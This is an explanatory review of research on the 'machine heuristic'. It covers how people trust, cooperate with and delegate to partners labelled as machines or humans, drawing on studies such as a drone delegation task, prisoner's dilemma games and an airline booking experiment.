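# The machine heuristic: what people expect of machine partners compared with human ones

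## What the machine heuristic is and how experiments compare machine and human partners

People often judge the same behaviour differently depending on whether they believe a person or a machine produced it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies of sympathetic messages, with over 6,000 participants. The researchers generated all the messages in the same way but varied the supposed author. Participants rated the messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them. *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) describes an older experiment with the opposite result, in which participants thought better of identical online news stories when told that a computer, rather than news editors, had selected them.

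The texts were identical, so they cannot explain either result. Readers made an assumption about the source. Communication researchers call one such assumption the *machine heuristic*. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that people apply without working through the evidence, for instance that a long message must be a strong one. People use the machine heuristic when they judge a partner or a source solely from the fact that it is a machine.

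In its original sense, the heuristic favours machines. Sundar explained the news result by saying that readers took a machine's selection to be objective and free of ideological bias. The formal definition in *Machine heuristic* (2024) is also based on the assumption that machines perform better than people. Others have extended the belief to security.

Research on teams and economic games often finds the opposite. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) review many experiments in which people cooperated less with machines than with humans. The *machine penalty* is how much less people cooperate with a partner they believe to be a machine than with one they believe to be human. Wang and colleagues also note that, outside the laboratory, drivers are more likely to refuse the right of way at a junction to an autonomous vehicle than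 to another driver.

Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, use "machine heuristic" for both attitudes. The "positive" machine heuristic is the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than humans, and the "negative" one is the belief that they cannot make nuanced, subjective judgements. This distinction helps explain the example of the sympathy messages, but it explains less about the junction, where the driver who pushes ahead presumably has no doubt that the car can brake.

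### Ability and goals

Trusting a partner involves at least two beliefs, one about what the partner can do and one about what it is trying to do. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, call these *inferred capability* and *inferred intention*. Either estimate can be wrong, particularly when the person has seen little of the partner. Their example is a passenger who trusts a self-driving car to handle a complicated road but suspects that it will cut corners on safety to arrive sooner. A belief that machines are accurate would raise the passenger's estimate of the car's capability but would not reduce this suspicion.

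Beliefs about a partner's goals matter more in some jobs than in others. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, compare two machines on which a military pilot's life might depend. The pilot sets a heading on the autopilot much as one picks a floor in a lift, but would probably recoil if an autonomous drone replaced a trusted wingman on a dangerous mission. The autopilot does a narrow job that the pilot can easily check, whereas the pilot has to believe that the drone will help when needed.

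Lyons and colleagues argue that members of a human team must have the same goals and also show that they intend to support them. *Shared intent* is the belief that a partner is pursuing the same goals as oneself or would make the same choices. The belief about choices is easier to measure, because an experimenter can ask participants what they would do and what they think their partner will do, then count how often the answers match.

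Researchers usually describe three grounds for trust. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) matched each ground in Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's widely used model of trust between people to a ground for trusting automated systems.

| Trust in a person | Trust in automation | The underlying question |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: skill and competence at the task | Performance: what the automation does, and how reliably | Can it do the job? |
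| Integrity: keeping to principles the other person accepts | Process: how the automation works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation | Does it go about the job in an acceptable way? |
| Benevolence: motives in line with the other person's | Purpose: why designers built it, and whether this use fits their intent | Is it on my side? |

Benevolence and purpose are the loosest match, because a person's motives are their own while a machine's purpose comes from its designers. Lee and See observe that operators often credit a machine with good purposes only if someone has told them what the designers meant it to do. Participants who know only that their partner is "a robot" may therefore have no view of its goals, and a low score on a rating scale could reflect either that or a belief that the robot is hostile.

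### The label design

Robots and people behave differently, so an experimenter who pairs some participants with robots and others with people learns little about the effect of *being* a machine. The standard solution is to keep the partner's behaviour the same, usually by having one computer program play every partner. The experimenter tells a random half of the participants that the partner is human and the other half that it is a machine, then compares how the two halves rate the partner and what they choose to do. This description of the partner, true or false, is called the *partner label*. Because participants get their label at random, a reliable difference between the halves must come from the label.

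Xie and colleagues used this simple design, with the same software under both labels. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, varied both the actual partner and the stated one. Some participants played a human and others a bot, and about half of each group was told the truth about their partner while the rest were told the opposite. This lets the researchers estimate how good the bot is at winning cooperation separately from how much cooperation it loses when people think it is a bot. They could not separate the two using only truthful labels.

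Researchers can compare human and machine partners without deceiving participants. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, told participants truthfully when they faced an AI agent, and matched the agent's choices to the pattern of human players' choices. Wang and colleagues were also truthful about every partner, but they gave their AI agents distinct personalities, so differences between human and machine partners in their experiment reflect how the partners behaved as well as how they were labeled.

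A weakness of this design is that participants may not believe the label. In the sympathy experiments, Rubin and colleagues found that readers who suspected, without any prompting, that AI had helped with a supposedly human message rated it as less empathic and supportive. If enough participants have such doubts, ratings in the two conditions become more similar and the measured effect is too small.

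The human and machine conditions can also differ in more than the partner's label. In *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues (2022) pre-recorded the partner's moves in both conditions, but the robot sat on a desk near the participant while the human partner went to another room. Any difference in results could partly reflect whether the partner was in the room. The wording of the label matters too. Karpus and colleagues at first described their AI as a system under development to reason similarly to humans, which is more specific than "a robot" and may set up different expectations.

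### Why ratings and choices can diverge

*Reported trust* is the trust a person states on a rating scale, whereas relying on a partner is a behavior. Lee and See distinguish the two. In their account, beliefs about a system inform an attitude of trust, which shapes an intention to rely on the system, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload also affects reliance, as does self-confidence, since people who think they can do better themselves have less reason to hand over the task.

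Participants also risk nothing when they rate a partner, whereas their choices in an experiment usually have money or points attached. Neither measure can replace the other, because some studies have found a difference between human and machine partners on only one of the two. Xie and colleagues found higher reported trust in the supposed human but no significant difference in how often people delegated. Alarcon and colleagues, with only 44 participants, found no difference in ratings, even though people risked more money with the robot after a breach of trust.

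### What a prior expectation does

A *prior expectation* is what a person believes about a partner before seeing it act. The simplest explanation of a label effect is that the label changes only this belief.

Suppose a participant wants to estimate how likely her partner is to make the same choice she would. We can represent her belief as a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. Its two numbers are like counts of matching and non-matching choices already seen, and its average is the first number divided by the sum of both. She starts at Beta(6,4), an average of 0.6, if the partner is labelled human, and at Beta(4,6), an average of 0.4, if the partner is labelled robot. Each matching choice then adds one to the first number, and each mismatch adds one to the second.

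| Evidence so far | Belief, "human" | Belief, "robot" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6/10 = 0.60 | 4/10 = 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 4 matches in 5 | 10/15 = 0.67 | 8/15 = 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 40 matches in 50 | 46/60 = 0.77 | 44/60 = 0.73 | 0.03 |

If both partners behave the same, the gap after *n* choices is 2/(10 + *n*), regardless of how many choices matched. A gap due only to priors should therefore be widest at the start and shrink with evidence. If it is just as wide after dozens of rounds, something besides priors is probably contributing to it.

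The example also gives another reason why ratings and choices diverge. Suppose the participant delegates the task whenever her belief is above 0.5. At first she would delegate to the human but not to the robot. After five choices she would delegate to both, but she would still rate the human 13 points higher on a 100-point scale.

This result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that she holds both priors equally firmly. If her prior about robots were Beta(40,60), a firmer prior with the same average of 0.4, then 40 matches in 50 rounds would raise it only to 0.53, and the gap would be 0.23, slightly wider than at the start. Enough evidence would still close the gap eventually.

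The second assumption is that a participant sees the same evidence under both labels. This can fail even when the same program is behind both, if the program reacts to what she does. The algorithm that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues used rewards cooperation and punishes prolonged defection, so a participant who starts out wary of a bot and acts on that wariness can be treated worse. A difference in priors could then persist because of the behavior it causes.

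### The prisoner's dilemma

Many of the experiments on cooperation use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the basic version, they can't communicate. The points in Karpus and colleagues' version are as follows, with the row player's first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 70 / 70 | 0 / 100 |
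| **Player defects** | 100 / 0 | 30 / 30 |

Defecting always earns a player 30 points more: 100 instead of 70 if the partner cooperates, and 30 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both players defect, they get 30 each, when they could have had 70 each by cooperating.

The temptation to defect is the same whatever the player expects the partner to do. If the player thinks the partner will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating earns 70*p* points on average and defecting earns 30 + 70*p*, which is always 30 more. In a single game, then, a player who cares only about points will defect against any partner. Yet people often cooperate in such games, even anonymously, so they must have other motives, such as concern for the partner, a norm of fairness or a wish to avoid guilt. Those motives may well depend on what they expect the partner to do and who they think the partner is.

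This leaves two explanations for a machine penalty, which Karpus and colleagues set out to separate. People might expect a machine to defect, and defect themselves to avoid being left with nothing. Or they might expect it to cooperate and feel freer to take the 100 points at its expense. The second explanation is called *algorithm exploitation*, which means defecting more often against machines than against people when one expects the partner to cooperate. Choices alone cannot separate the explanations because both lead to defection, so the experimenter also has to ask players to predict what their partner will do. In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) combined choices and predictions to identify players who defected while expecting their partner to cooperate.

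When the same two players meet over many rounds, their expectations of each other also matter for earning points. Each can reward or punish the other for earlier choices, so cooperating now may earn a player more points later if the partner tends to reciprocate. A player may also defect to retaliate, to test the partner or because the last round is near, which makes exploitation harder to identify. Karpus and colleagues chose one-shot games for this reason.

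## A drone task: the same software described as a robot or as a person

People may trust a machine less because they doubt its ability or because they doubt its goals. To tell which, an experimenter has to ask the same people about ability, goals and trust, then see whether they hand over the task. Xie and colleagues did this with 400 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each participant played a drone game and repeatedly decided whether to let a partner choose where the drone would fly. Half read that the partner was a robot, and half that it was another player who would operate the drone remotely. The same computer program played every partner.

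The survey took 30 minutes and paid $3. People with higher scores could earn another $10, so participants had a small financial incentive to choose carefully.

### The tasks and the price of taking control

The drone had three tasks, each with a choice between two locations. In the searching task, it photographed targets, and the locations differed in their weather and number of targets. In the mapping task, both locations had the same weather, but one allowed a map with wide coverage and low accuracy, while the other allowed an accurate map of a smaller area. In the fire-fighting task, it dropped water or chemicals on fires, and the locations differed in the number and intensity of fires.

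| Task | Ability needed | Trade-off between the locations |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Taking photographs in various weather | More targets or a better chance of success |
| Mapping | Taking photographs in various weather | Wider coverage or higher accuracy |
| Fire-fighting | Putting out fires | More targets or a better chance of success |

Searching therefore shares an ability with mapping and a trade-off with fire-fighting. Someone who sees the drone take good photographs in the rain learns something useful about mapping but little about fires, and the reverse is true for someone who sees the partner gamble on the stormier location.

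In every scenario, the participant could leave the decision to the partner or take control and send the drone to a location of their choice. Taking control deducted three points from the participant's score. The participant earned the points on offer if the mission succeeded and nothing if it failed, so taking control and then failing meant a net loss of three points.

The same drone flew the mission either way, so spending the three points mainly changed where it went. Participants who expected the partner to pick the location they wanted had little reason to spend them. Some may have done so anyway, because delegating also means losing control, as Candrian and Scherer (2022) point out in *Rise of the machines*.

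### Four versions of the partner

The program had four versions, which combined high or low capability with high or low risk-taking. Each participant saw only one version, so about 50 people saw each version under each label.

Capability was the drone's success rate in the searching task:

| Weather | High capability | Low capability |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 66% |
| Rain | 83% | 0% |
| Thunderstorm | 66% | 0% |

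Intention, in this experiment, was the program's attitude to risk. The program chose the location with the highest expected utility, which is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability. It valued a result of *o* targets at

U(*o*) = (1 − e^(−α*o*)) / α

α sets how the program treats risk. If α is positive, each extra target is worth less than the one before, so the program avoids gambles. A negative α makes each extra target worth more, so the program seeks gambles out. As α approaches zero, U(*o*) approaches *o*, and the program just counts targets. Xie and colleagues set α at 0.8 for the risk-averse versions and −0.2 for the risk-seeking ones.

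Suppose that one location has clear weather and four targets, while the other has a thunderstorm and six. A high-capability drone will find four targets for certain at the clear location, or six with probability 0.66 at the stormy one. The stormy location yields 3.96 targets on average, so a program that only counted targets would be almost indifferent. The other two are not:

| Program | Value of four for certain | Value of six with probability 0.66 | Choice |
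|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse (α = 0.8) | 1.20 | 0.66 × 1.24 = 0.82 | Four for certain |
| Risk-seeking (α = −0.2) | 6.13 | 0.66 × 11.60 = 7.66 | The gamble |

Values can be compared only within a row. The risk-averse program values six targets barely more than four (1.24 against 1.20), so the possible gain does not justify a one-in-three chance of finding nothing. The risk-seeking program values six nearly twice as much as four.

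Participants could mostly tell the cautious low-capability version from the bold one, which is hard to explain. Both versions succeeded only in clear weather, so if the program had used its own success rates, both would have gone to the clear location. The program probably based its choices on other probabilities, perhaps the ones that participants saw on the screen.

"Intention" has a narrow meaning here. Neither attitude to risk is hostile or selfish, and a participant could reasonably prefer either. But participants knew that the partner might not be pursuing the goals they themselves earned points for.

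### What participants answered, and when

Everyone began with the searching task, after a trial scenario that they could play until they felt ready. Each of its five scenarios had the same four stages:

1. Participants chose the location they would prefer, then predicted which one the partner would choose and whether it would succeed there.
2. They decided whether to delegate or take control, and explained why.
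3. They saw the outcome and their points.
4. They rated their agreement with three statements from 0 to 100: that the drone was excellent at finding targets in all weather, that it went for more targets by choosing the riskier option, and that overall they trusted it to perform the task autonomously.

Three mapping and three fire-fighting scenarios followed, with similar questions but no outcomes. Xie and colleagues left these out to see how participants applied what they had already learned, since new results would have changed participants' minds.

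The researchers also used the stage 1 answers to measure shared intent. They called this measure *alignment* and calculated it as how well the predicted choice matched the participant's own preference. Participants separately rated how similar the partner's decisions were to their own.

### Reading ability and risk from behaviour

Participants in the robot group formed roughly accurate beliefs about both capability and risk-taking. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the high-capability versions an average capability score of 0.52 and the low-capability versions 0.29. For risk-taking, they gave the risk-seeking versions 0.66 and the risk-averse versions 0.42. At the end of the survey, they picked which of the four types they had met, and about 61% chose correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

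Participants had the most trouble with the partner that was both incapable and cautious. Xie and colleagues suggest that it seemed more capable than it was because it kept choosing the safe option and so succeeded more often. Beliefs about a partner's ability and beliefs about its goals can therefore distort each other, even when the program keeps ability and goals separate.

To test whether the two beliefs carry over to new tasks separately, the researchers compared each person's ratings across tasks. A smaller difference meant that more of the belief had transferred. The same group's earlier paper, *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), studied transfer for ability alone. It found that how much trust carries over depends on how similar and how difficult the tasks seem, and on how well the robot has performed.

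Xie and colleagues define a smaller difference between two tasks' ratings as more transfer. Capability ratings differed by 0.14 between searching and mapping, which need the same ability, and by 0.17 between searching and fire-fighting, which do not. Intention ratings differed by 0.22 between searching and mapping and by 0.16 between searching and fire-fighting, which involve the same kind of risk. Inferred intention therefore transferred more from searching to fire-fighting, as the researchers had predicted. They write that it transferred more to mapping, but this is probably just a wording error.

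The evidence for separate transfer is fairly weak. The differences are three and six points on a 100-point scale. The intention question also had to change for the mapping task because there was no riskier location to choose. People may answer two different questions less consistently than the same question asked twice.

### Trust ratings and delegation follow different beliefs

Pooling the three tasks for the robot group, Xie and colleagues estimated how the two beliefs predict reported trust:

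trust = 0.21 + 0.42 × capability + 0.18 × intention

A participant who rated the partner's capability 10 points higher (out of 100) tended to report 4.2 points more trust, while a risk-taking rating 10 points higher went with 1.8 points more. Both relationships were statistically very clear, but they may not be causal. Each participant gave all three ratings on the same occasion, so someone who liked the partner might have rated it higher on everything.

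For delegation, the researchers instead predicted the log-odds of handing over the task, a transformed probability that is zero at 50% and rises as delegation becomes more likely. They added two predictors: the participant's own preference and the part of each trust rating that capability and intention did not explain. Preference equals 1 if the participant would have chosen the riskier location, or the more accurate map in the mapping task, and 0 otherwise.

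| Term | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Constant | 1.36 |
| Inferred capability | 0.94 |
| Inferred intention (risk-taking) | −1.80 |
| Unexplained part of trust | 2.46 |
| Participant prefers the riskier option | −2.35 |
| Preference × inferred intention | 3.99 |

A reputation for risk-taking makes delegation less likely among participants who preferred the safer option and more likely among those who preferred the riskier one. The coefficient of −1.80 is the effect of inferred intention for the first group only, because for them the last term is zero. For the second group, the effect is −1.80 + 3.99 = 2.19.

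In probabilities, for a partner with a capability score of 0.5 and an average level of unexplained trust, the model gives:

| Participant's own preference | Partner seems cautious (0.2) | Partner seems bold (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Safer option | 81% delegate | 60% delegate |
| Riskier option | 48% delegate | 77% delegate |

Participants in both groups are more willing to delegate to a partner who resembles them. This is the study's main evidence that shared intent matters for delegation, and averaging the two groups together would hide it.

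Intention predicts delegation better than capability does, even though capability has more than twice the coefficient of intention in predicting reported trust. Xie and colleagues compared the two beliefs by removing terms from the delegation model and looking at the Akaike information criterion, a score that gets worse (higher) when a model fits less well for its number of terms. Removing intention worsened the score by 84 points, and removing capability worsened it by 39. A model with only reported trust was 82 points worse than the full one. Asking people what they think the partner will try to do therefore helps predict whether they will hand over a task, beyond asking how much they trust it.

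The design makes this result more likely. Players gave up three points to take control, and mostly this only changed the destination, so a player who cared only about the score would do it only when they expected the partner to choose a different destination from theirs. Shared intent could matter much less in a job where everyone wants the same thing and the only doubt is whether the machine can do it.

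The decision was also all or nothing. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) distinguishes a single transfer of control like this from work that a person and an AI system pass back and forth in many small decisions. It defends the simpler case as a baseline, arguing that longer exchanges still consist of accepting or rejecting particular contributions.

### The robot and the "other player" compared

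All the results so far come from people who believed they had a robot partner. The comparison between labels also includes the other 200 participants. The last column of the table below gives the size of each difference in standard deviations, calculated from the test statistics. By a common convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Measure | Result | *p* | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported trust | Higher for the supposed human | 0.01 | 0.28 |
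| Inferred intention (risk-taking) | Higher for the supposed human | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Alignment with own choices | Higher for the supposed human | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Similarity of decision-making | Higher for the supposed human | 0.0002 | 0.39 |
| Inferred capability | No significant difference | not given | not given |
| Delegation | No significant difference | 0.32 | 0.10 |

A higher score for inferred intention means that participants thought the supposed human took more risks, not that they credited it with better motives. The evidence for a difference in shared intent comes from the alignment and similarity measures. Participants more often predicted that the supposed human would make the same choice they would, and more often felt that it decided as they did.

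The label could well have affected delegation as much as it affected reported trust, even though the difference in delegation was not statistically significant. The estimated difference is 0.10 standard deviations in favour of the supposed human, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.10 to 0.30. That interval includes both zero and 0.28, the size of the difference in reported trust. With 200 people in each group, an experiment would detect a true difference of 0.2 only about half the time. We therefore cannot conclude from these data that the label changes what people say about a partner but not what they do.

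Other experiments make it more plausible that the effect on behaviour is small or absent. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, pooled studies in which human and machine partners performed equally well. Across 18 studies, behavioural trust was only 0.02 standard deviations lower for machines, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.12. Across 25 studies, reported trust was 0.11 standard deviations lower, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.01. A Bayesian analysis, which compares the evidence for and against a difference, found strong evidence of no difference in behaviour but was ambiguous about reported trust. Results varied a great deal between studies, so these averages don't reliably predict the effect in any particular task.

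Research on advice shows a similar split between ratings and behaviour. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of work on human-like agents, describes a 2019 experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which participants reported more trust in an agent that looked more human but did not rely more on its advice.

#### Did the label really leave capability unchanged?

The lack of a difference in capability needs more careful interpretation than the other results. In the human condition, the other player chose the location, but the drone still had to fly through the storm and take the pictures. Xie and colleagues suggest that participants therefore treated capability as a property of the drone. The item also named the drone ("The UAV is excellent at finding the targets…"), so participants had no obvious way to rate the other player's ability.

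The wording cannot be the whole explanation, because the statements about risk-taking and trust also named the drone, and the label affected both. However, participants could more easily read those statements as also being about the other player, because that player chose between locations. The similarity item referred directly to "the other player's decisions" in the human condition, and it showed the largest difference.

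The survey ended by asking participants what type of *agent* they had met, and their answers suggest that the label may have affected judgements of ability after all. Averaged over the four versions, 68% of those told their partner was human chose one of the two "highly capable" descriptions, compared with 55% of those told it was a robot. Most of the gap comes from the incapable, cautious version, which only about a third of the robot group called highly capable, compared with 62.5% of the human group.

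Xie and colleagues mention that confusion about this version was worse in the human group but do not test the overall difference. That difference is about two and a half standard errors, which would normally be significant, but a comparison chosen after seeing the data deserves less weight than a planned one. The study at least does not establish that people think robots and humans are equally capable. Zhou and colleagues found that people rate machines, on average, 0.46 standard deviations less competent than human partners who perform equally well. The gap was smaller and no longer significant when the two partners looked alike.

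### Whether prior expectations explain the difference

Xie and colleagues conclude that the comparison between the robot and person labels "points to a potential difference in people's prior expectations" of humans and machines. This is plausible because the program behaved the same way under both labels.

They never measured those expectations, though. Participants first rated trust, capability and intention after the first scored outcome, and most would already have seen the program at work in the trial scenario. A difference at that stage could equally come from different starting points or from different readings of the same evidence. For instance, someone who expected a robot and another player to do equally well might still put the player's failure in a thunderstorm down to bad luck and the robot's down to a fault.

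Participants' predictions could help decide between these explanations. In the first searching scenario, they predicted the partner's choice before seeing how it turned out. If the label affected only prior expectations, the gap in alignment should be widest in that scenario and shrink over the next four as evidence accumulated. If the label changed how people read the evidence, the gap could grow. The published comparison gives a single alignment result for the whole experiment, which is compatible with either pattern. Even the first prediction would be an imperfect measure of prior expectations, because it came after the trial scenario.

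Experiments can also control what people expect of the partner's ability. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) randomly assigned participants a human or a machine to which they could delegate a logic task. Before deciding, participants in the human condition saw a chart of how well the other people in the room had performed, and those in the machine condition saw a chart for an algorithm programmed to make errors at the same rate. If people still delegate differently after seeing matching charts, a difference in expected ability is an unlikely cause. In the drone task, a similar chart of the partner's past choices would control what people expect about shared intent.

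#### Measuring expected similarity directly

He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, measured expectations without first showing participants any behaviour. They had 300 people make a series of economic choices and then predict what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user. Another 300 made the same choices and predicted what other people would choose. Participants earned a bonus for accurate predictions and received no feedback until the end.

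Two of the choices concerned risk, as in the drone task. In one, participants could bet any part of 100 tokens on a 35% chance of tripling it. For every 10 more tokens they bet, they predicted that the AI would bet 3.7 more and other people 3.3 more. In the other, which had better odds and a limit of 200 tokens, the figures were 4.4 and 3.6. People evidently assume that others share their taste for risk, and they assumed this of an AI about as much as of other people.

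Participants greatly overestimated how much the AI would bet. In the 100-token task, they bet 32 tokens on average and predicted that the AI would bet 36, but GPT-4o, the model the researchers used, bet only 12. Those who predicted other people's bets were much closer, predicting 33 against an actual average of 31.

These results count against the idea that people generally expect a machine's attitude to risk to be less like their own, but they do not refute Xie and colleagues' explanation of their own experiment. People have an obvious reason to expect a chatbot acting for a human user to choose as a human would, whereas participants in the drone task knew that their partner might have other aims. "A robot" in 2019 probably also made people think of something quite different from a chatbot in 2025. In several decisions about giving money away, He and colleagues found that people projected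 their own preferences onto the AI noticeably less than onto other people. Whether people expect a machine to share their preferences may depend on the kind of preference.

He and colleagues also show mathematically why such beliefs matter for delegation. Suppose the AI does what would be best for the average person, and someone's own ideal choice differs from this by θ. If the loss from a poor choice is the square of the error, that person loses θ² by delegating. If they wrongly expect the AI to share a fraction ρ of their individual preference, they will think the error is only (1 − ρ)θ and the loss only (1 − ρ)²θ². With ρ at 0.44, the value from the 200-token bet, the loss they expect is about 31% of the real one, so they will delegate too often.

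### What happens when a robot adopts the person's goals

Participants in the drone task inferred shared intent, so its link with delegation is a correlation. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, instead changed the robot's goals and measured the effect.

Their participants searched 40 sites in a simulated town for possible threats. At each site, a robot recommended whether to send in an armoured vehicle first, which protected the searcher but took about 15 seconds. People differ in how they weigh safety against speed, so the researchers tested three versions of the robot. One had fixed priorities and assumed that the person shared them. Another inferred the person's priorities from their choices but still based its recommendations on its own. The third inferred the person's priorities and adopted them. Each of 24 students completed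 a mission with every version, without knowing which was which.

| | Fixed priorities | Learns the person's priorities but keeps its own | Adopts the person's priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations accepted, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |

The middle column serves as a control and shows that learning what the person wanted made almost no difference to trust unless the robot acted on it. Ratings and behaviour also changed together here, whereas the partner label in the drone task had a clear effect only on ratings.

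The behavioural result is weaker than it looks. Participants could see the estimated threat level, and Bhat and colleagues observe that participants chose in much the same way whichever robot they had. People will agree more often with a robot that recommends what they were going to do anyway, even if they ignore its advice. Team performance did not differ significantly between versions. The effect may also depend on how common threats are. In the researchers' simulations, mismatched priorities damaged trust when threats were common but had little effect when they were rare, and the experiment with people used a fairly dangerous mission, with threats at 23 of the 40 sites.

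The group behind the drone task later built a robot that reasons about goals and abilities together. In *Getting to Know One Another*, Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020) had 28 people work with a robot to collect the items on a shopping list that only the person knew. Neither partner could pick up everything. A person might therefore leave an item on the shelf because it is not on the list or because they cannot lift it, and a robot that ignores the second possibility will misread the goal. Participants in the drone task faced the reverse problem, because the incapable but cautious drone's careful choices made it look skilled.

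Lee and colleagues designed a robot that keeps estimates of its human partner's goal and abilities. It can also demonstrate what it cannot do, so that the person does not expect too much of it. It earned higher scores with real people than a version without these features, and there was some evidence that they trusted it more.

Everyone in the shopping and town-search experiments knew they were working with a machine, so neither study tests the effect of the label. No one appears to have directly replicated the drone experiment's comparison between a robot and a supposed human.

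## An airline booking: when people trust the machine more

In the drone task, participants reported less trust in a partner they believed to be a robot. In an experiment on airline bookings, however, Sundar and Kim (2019) found that people were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine than to a human. The researchers attributed this to the machine heuristic in its original, favourable sense.

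### From cue to judgement

Sundar introduced the machine heuristic as part of the MAIN model, which describes how people decide what to believe online. The model is named after four features of digital media: modality (text, sound or video), agency (who or what appears to be the source), interactivity and navigability. These features can affect credibility whatever the content is. A feature gives people a cue, the cue brings a rule of thumb to mind, and the rule leads to a judgement. The table compares Sundar's example of a shopping site with the airline booking.

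| Step | Shopping site | Airline booking |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Interactivity | Agency |
| Cue | An invitation to chat with customer service | Signs that the booking agent is a machine |
| Rule of thumb | Responsiveness means good service | Machines are more secure than people |
| Judgement | The site is credible | It is safe to enter a card number |

A cue has this effect only if the person notices it when making the decision and the rule is relevant to that decision. The rule must also be *accessible*, meaning that it comes to mind easily, as frequently used rules do. Accessibility differs between people, which gave Sundar and Kim a way to test the model.

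Even in 2008, Sundar expected people to favour machines only for some things. A human-like face or voice can make users feel they are dealing with a social being, which weakens the machine heuristic. Sundar thought this feeling might make emotional content more credible, while the machine heuristic would help with tasks such as selecting news objectively.

The early evidence for the heuristic was indirect. In the news experiment that Sundar describes, participants preferred the computer to the editors, but they liked other readers best, so they may simply have had a low opinion of editors.

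### The booking experiment

Sundar and Kim recruited 160 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to find and buy a plane ticket with the help of either a machine or a human chat agent. After returning the flight information, the agent asked for the participant's credit card details. Participants also responded to five statements about machines, which measured how strongly they believed in the machine heuristic.

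Participants were more likely to disclose their details to the machine than to the human agent. Those who believed strongly in the heuristic were more likely to disclose them to the machine than those who did not, but the two groups did not differ when the agent was human.

This second result is the better evidence for Sundar's model. If believers were just more trusting, or more careless with their data, they would have disclosed more to the human agent as well, but the belief made a difference only when the agent was a machine. For participants who did not hold the belief, the type of agent made no difference.

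The link with belief is still a correlation, because the researchers did not assign the belief at random. People who think machines are secure may also have bought more tickets from automated sites without trouble, and that experience alone could make them more willing to pay a machine. The sample was also small for testing whether the effect differs between believers and others. If participants were split evenly by belief and by agent, each combination had about 40 people, and the estimated difference has twice the standard error of the overall effect.

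Participants also reported whether they intended to provide the card details, according to Penn State's announcement of the study, *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information* (2019). A stated intention is closer to reported trust than to a decision with something at stake.

Factors other than the machine heuristic also affect what people disclose to machines. *Trusting in Machines* describes an experiment in which over 300 people either talked or typed to a chatbot on a phone, which talked or typed back. Talking made them more willing to share personal information such as their location or card details. The researchers had predicted this partly because a talking machine should seem more human, whereas in Sundar's model human-like features weaken the machine heuristic. The two ideas are compatible, since a voice could make people less confident in a machine's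 objectivity and still put them at ease. Because everyone dealt with a machine, the experiment cannot show whether they would have told a person more or less.

### A scale for the belief

Researchers have measured the machine heuristic with different questions, which makes their results hard to compare. Yang and Sundar's *Machine heuristic* (2024), which formally defined the concept, presents a standard scale developed through three surveys of 1,129 people in total. In the first, 270 people answered open-ended questions, and the researchers wrote the scale's items from these answers and their definition. They then gave the items to 448 people and used exploratory factor analysis to find groups of items that people tend to answer alike. In a third survey, of 411 people, they tested whether the same groups fitted new data.

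The result was seven items that measure the strength of the belief and six sets of words that describe machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. The seven items all reflect a single belief, so someone who agrees with one should tend to agree with the others. The sets of words are "formative indicators", which contribute to the belief but need not go together, just as income and education both contribute to social status even though a person can have a high income and little education.

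"Rigid" and "superfluous" are unfavourable, and "complex" could be praise or criticism. Such words can still belong in a scale of machine superiority. A booking system too rigid to make an exception for a deserving customer also can't make one for a friend. Someone can therefore believe that machines perform better than people without liking them much. The descriptions cover how machines work and how well, but not whose interests they serve.

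### Does the belief matter only for machines?

Sundar and Kim's main result has partly held up. Wischnewski and Krämer (2022), in *Can AI Reduce Motivated Reasoning in News Consumption?*, gave participants a short article on gender-neutral language in Germany. Humans had written every version, but the byline named either a journalist or a news algorithm. Participants rated the article's credibility from 1 to 7, then said how much they agreed that work done by a machine is objective, error-free, unbiased and accurate.

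Among the 394 people with an opinion on the topic, the byline made no difference overall. It did make a difference once the researchers took the belief into account. In their regression model, each extra point of belief raised the credibility of the supposed AI article by 0.32 points and that of the supposed human one by only 0.10. The model implies these differences:

| Belief in the machine heuristic (1 to 7) | More credible author | Difference in credibility |
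|---|---|---|
| 2 | Human | 0.51 |
| 4 | Human | 0.07 |
| 6 | AI | 0.37 |

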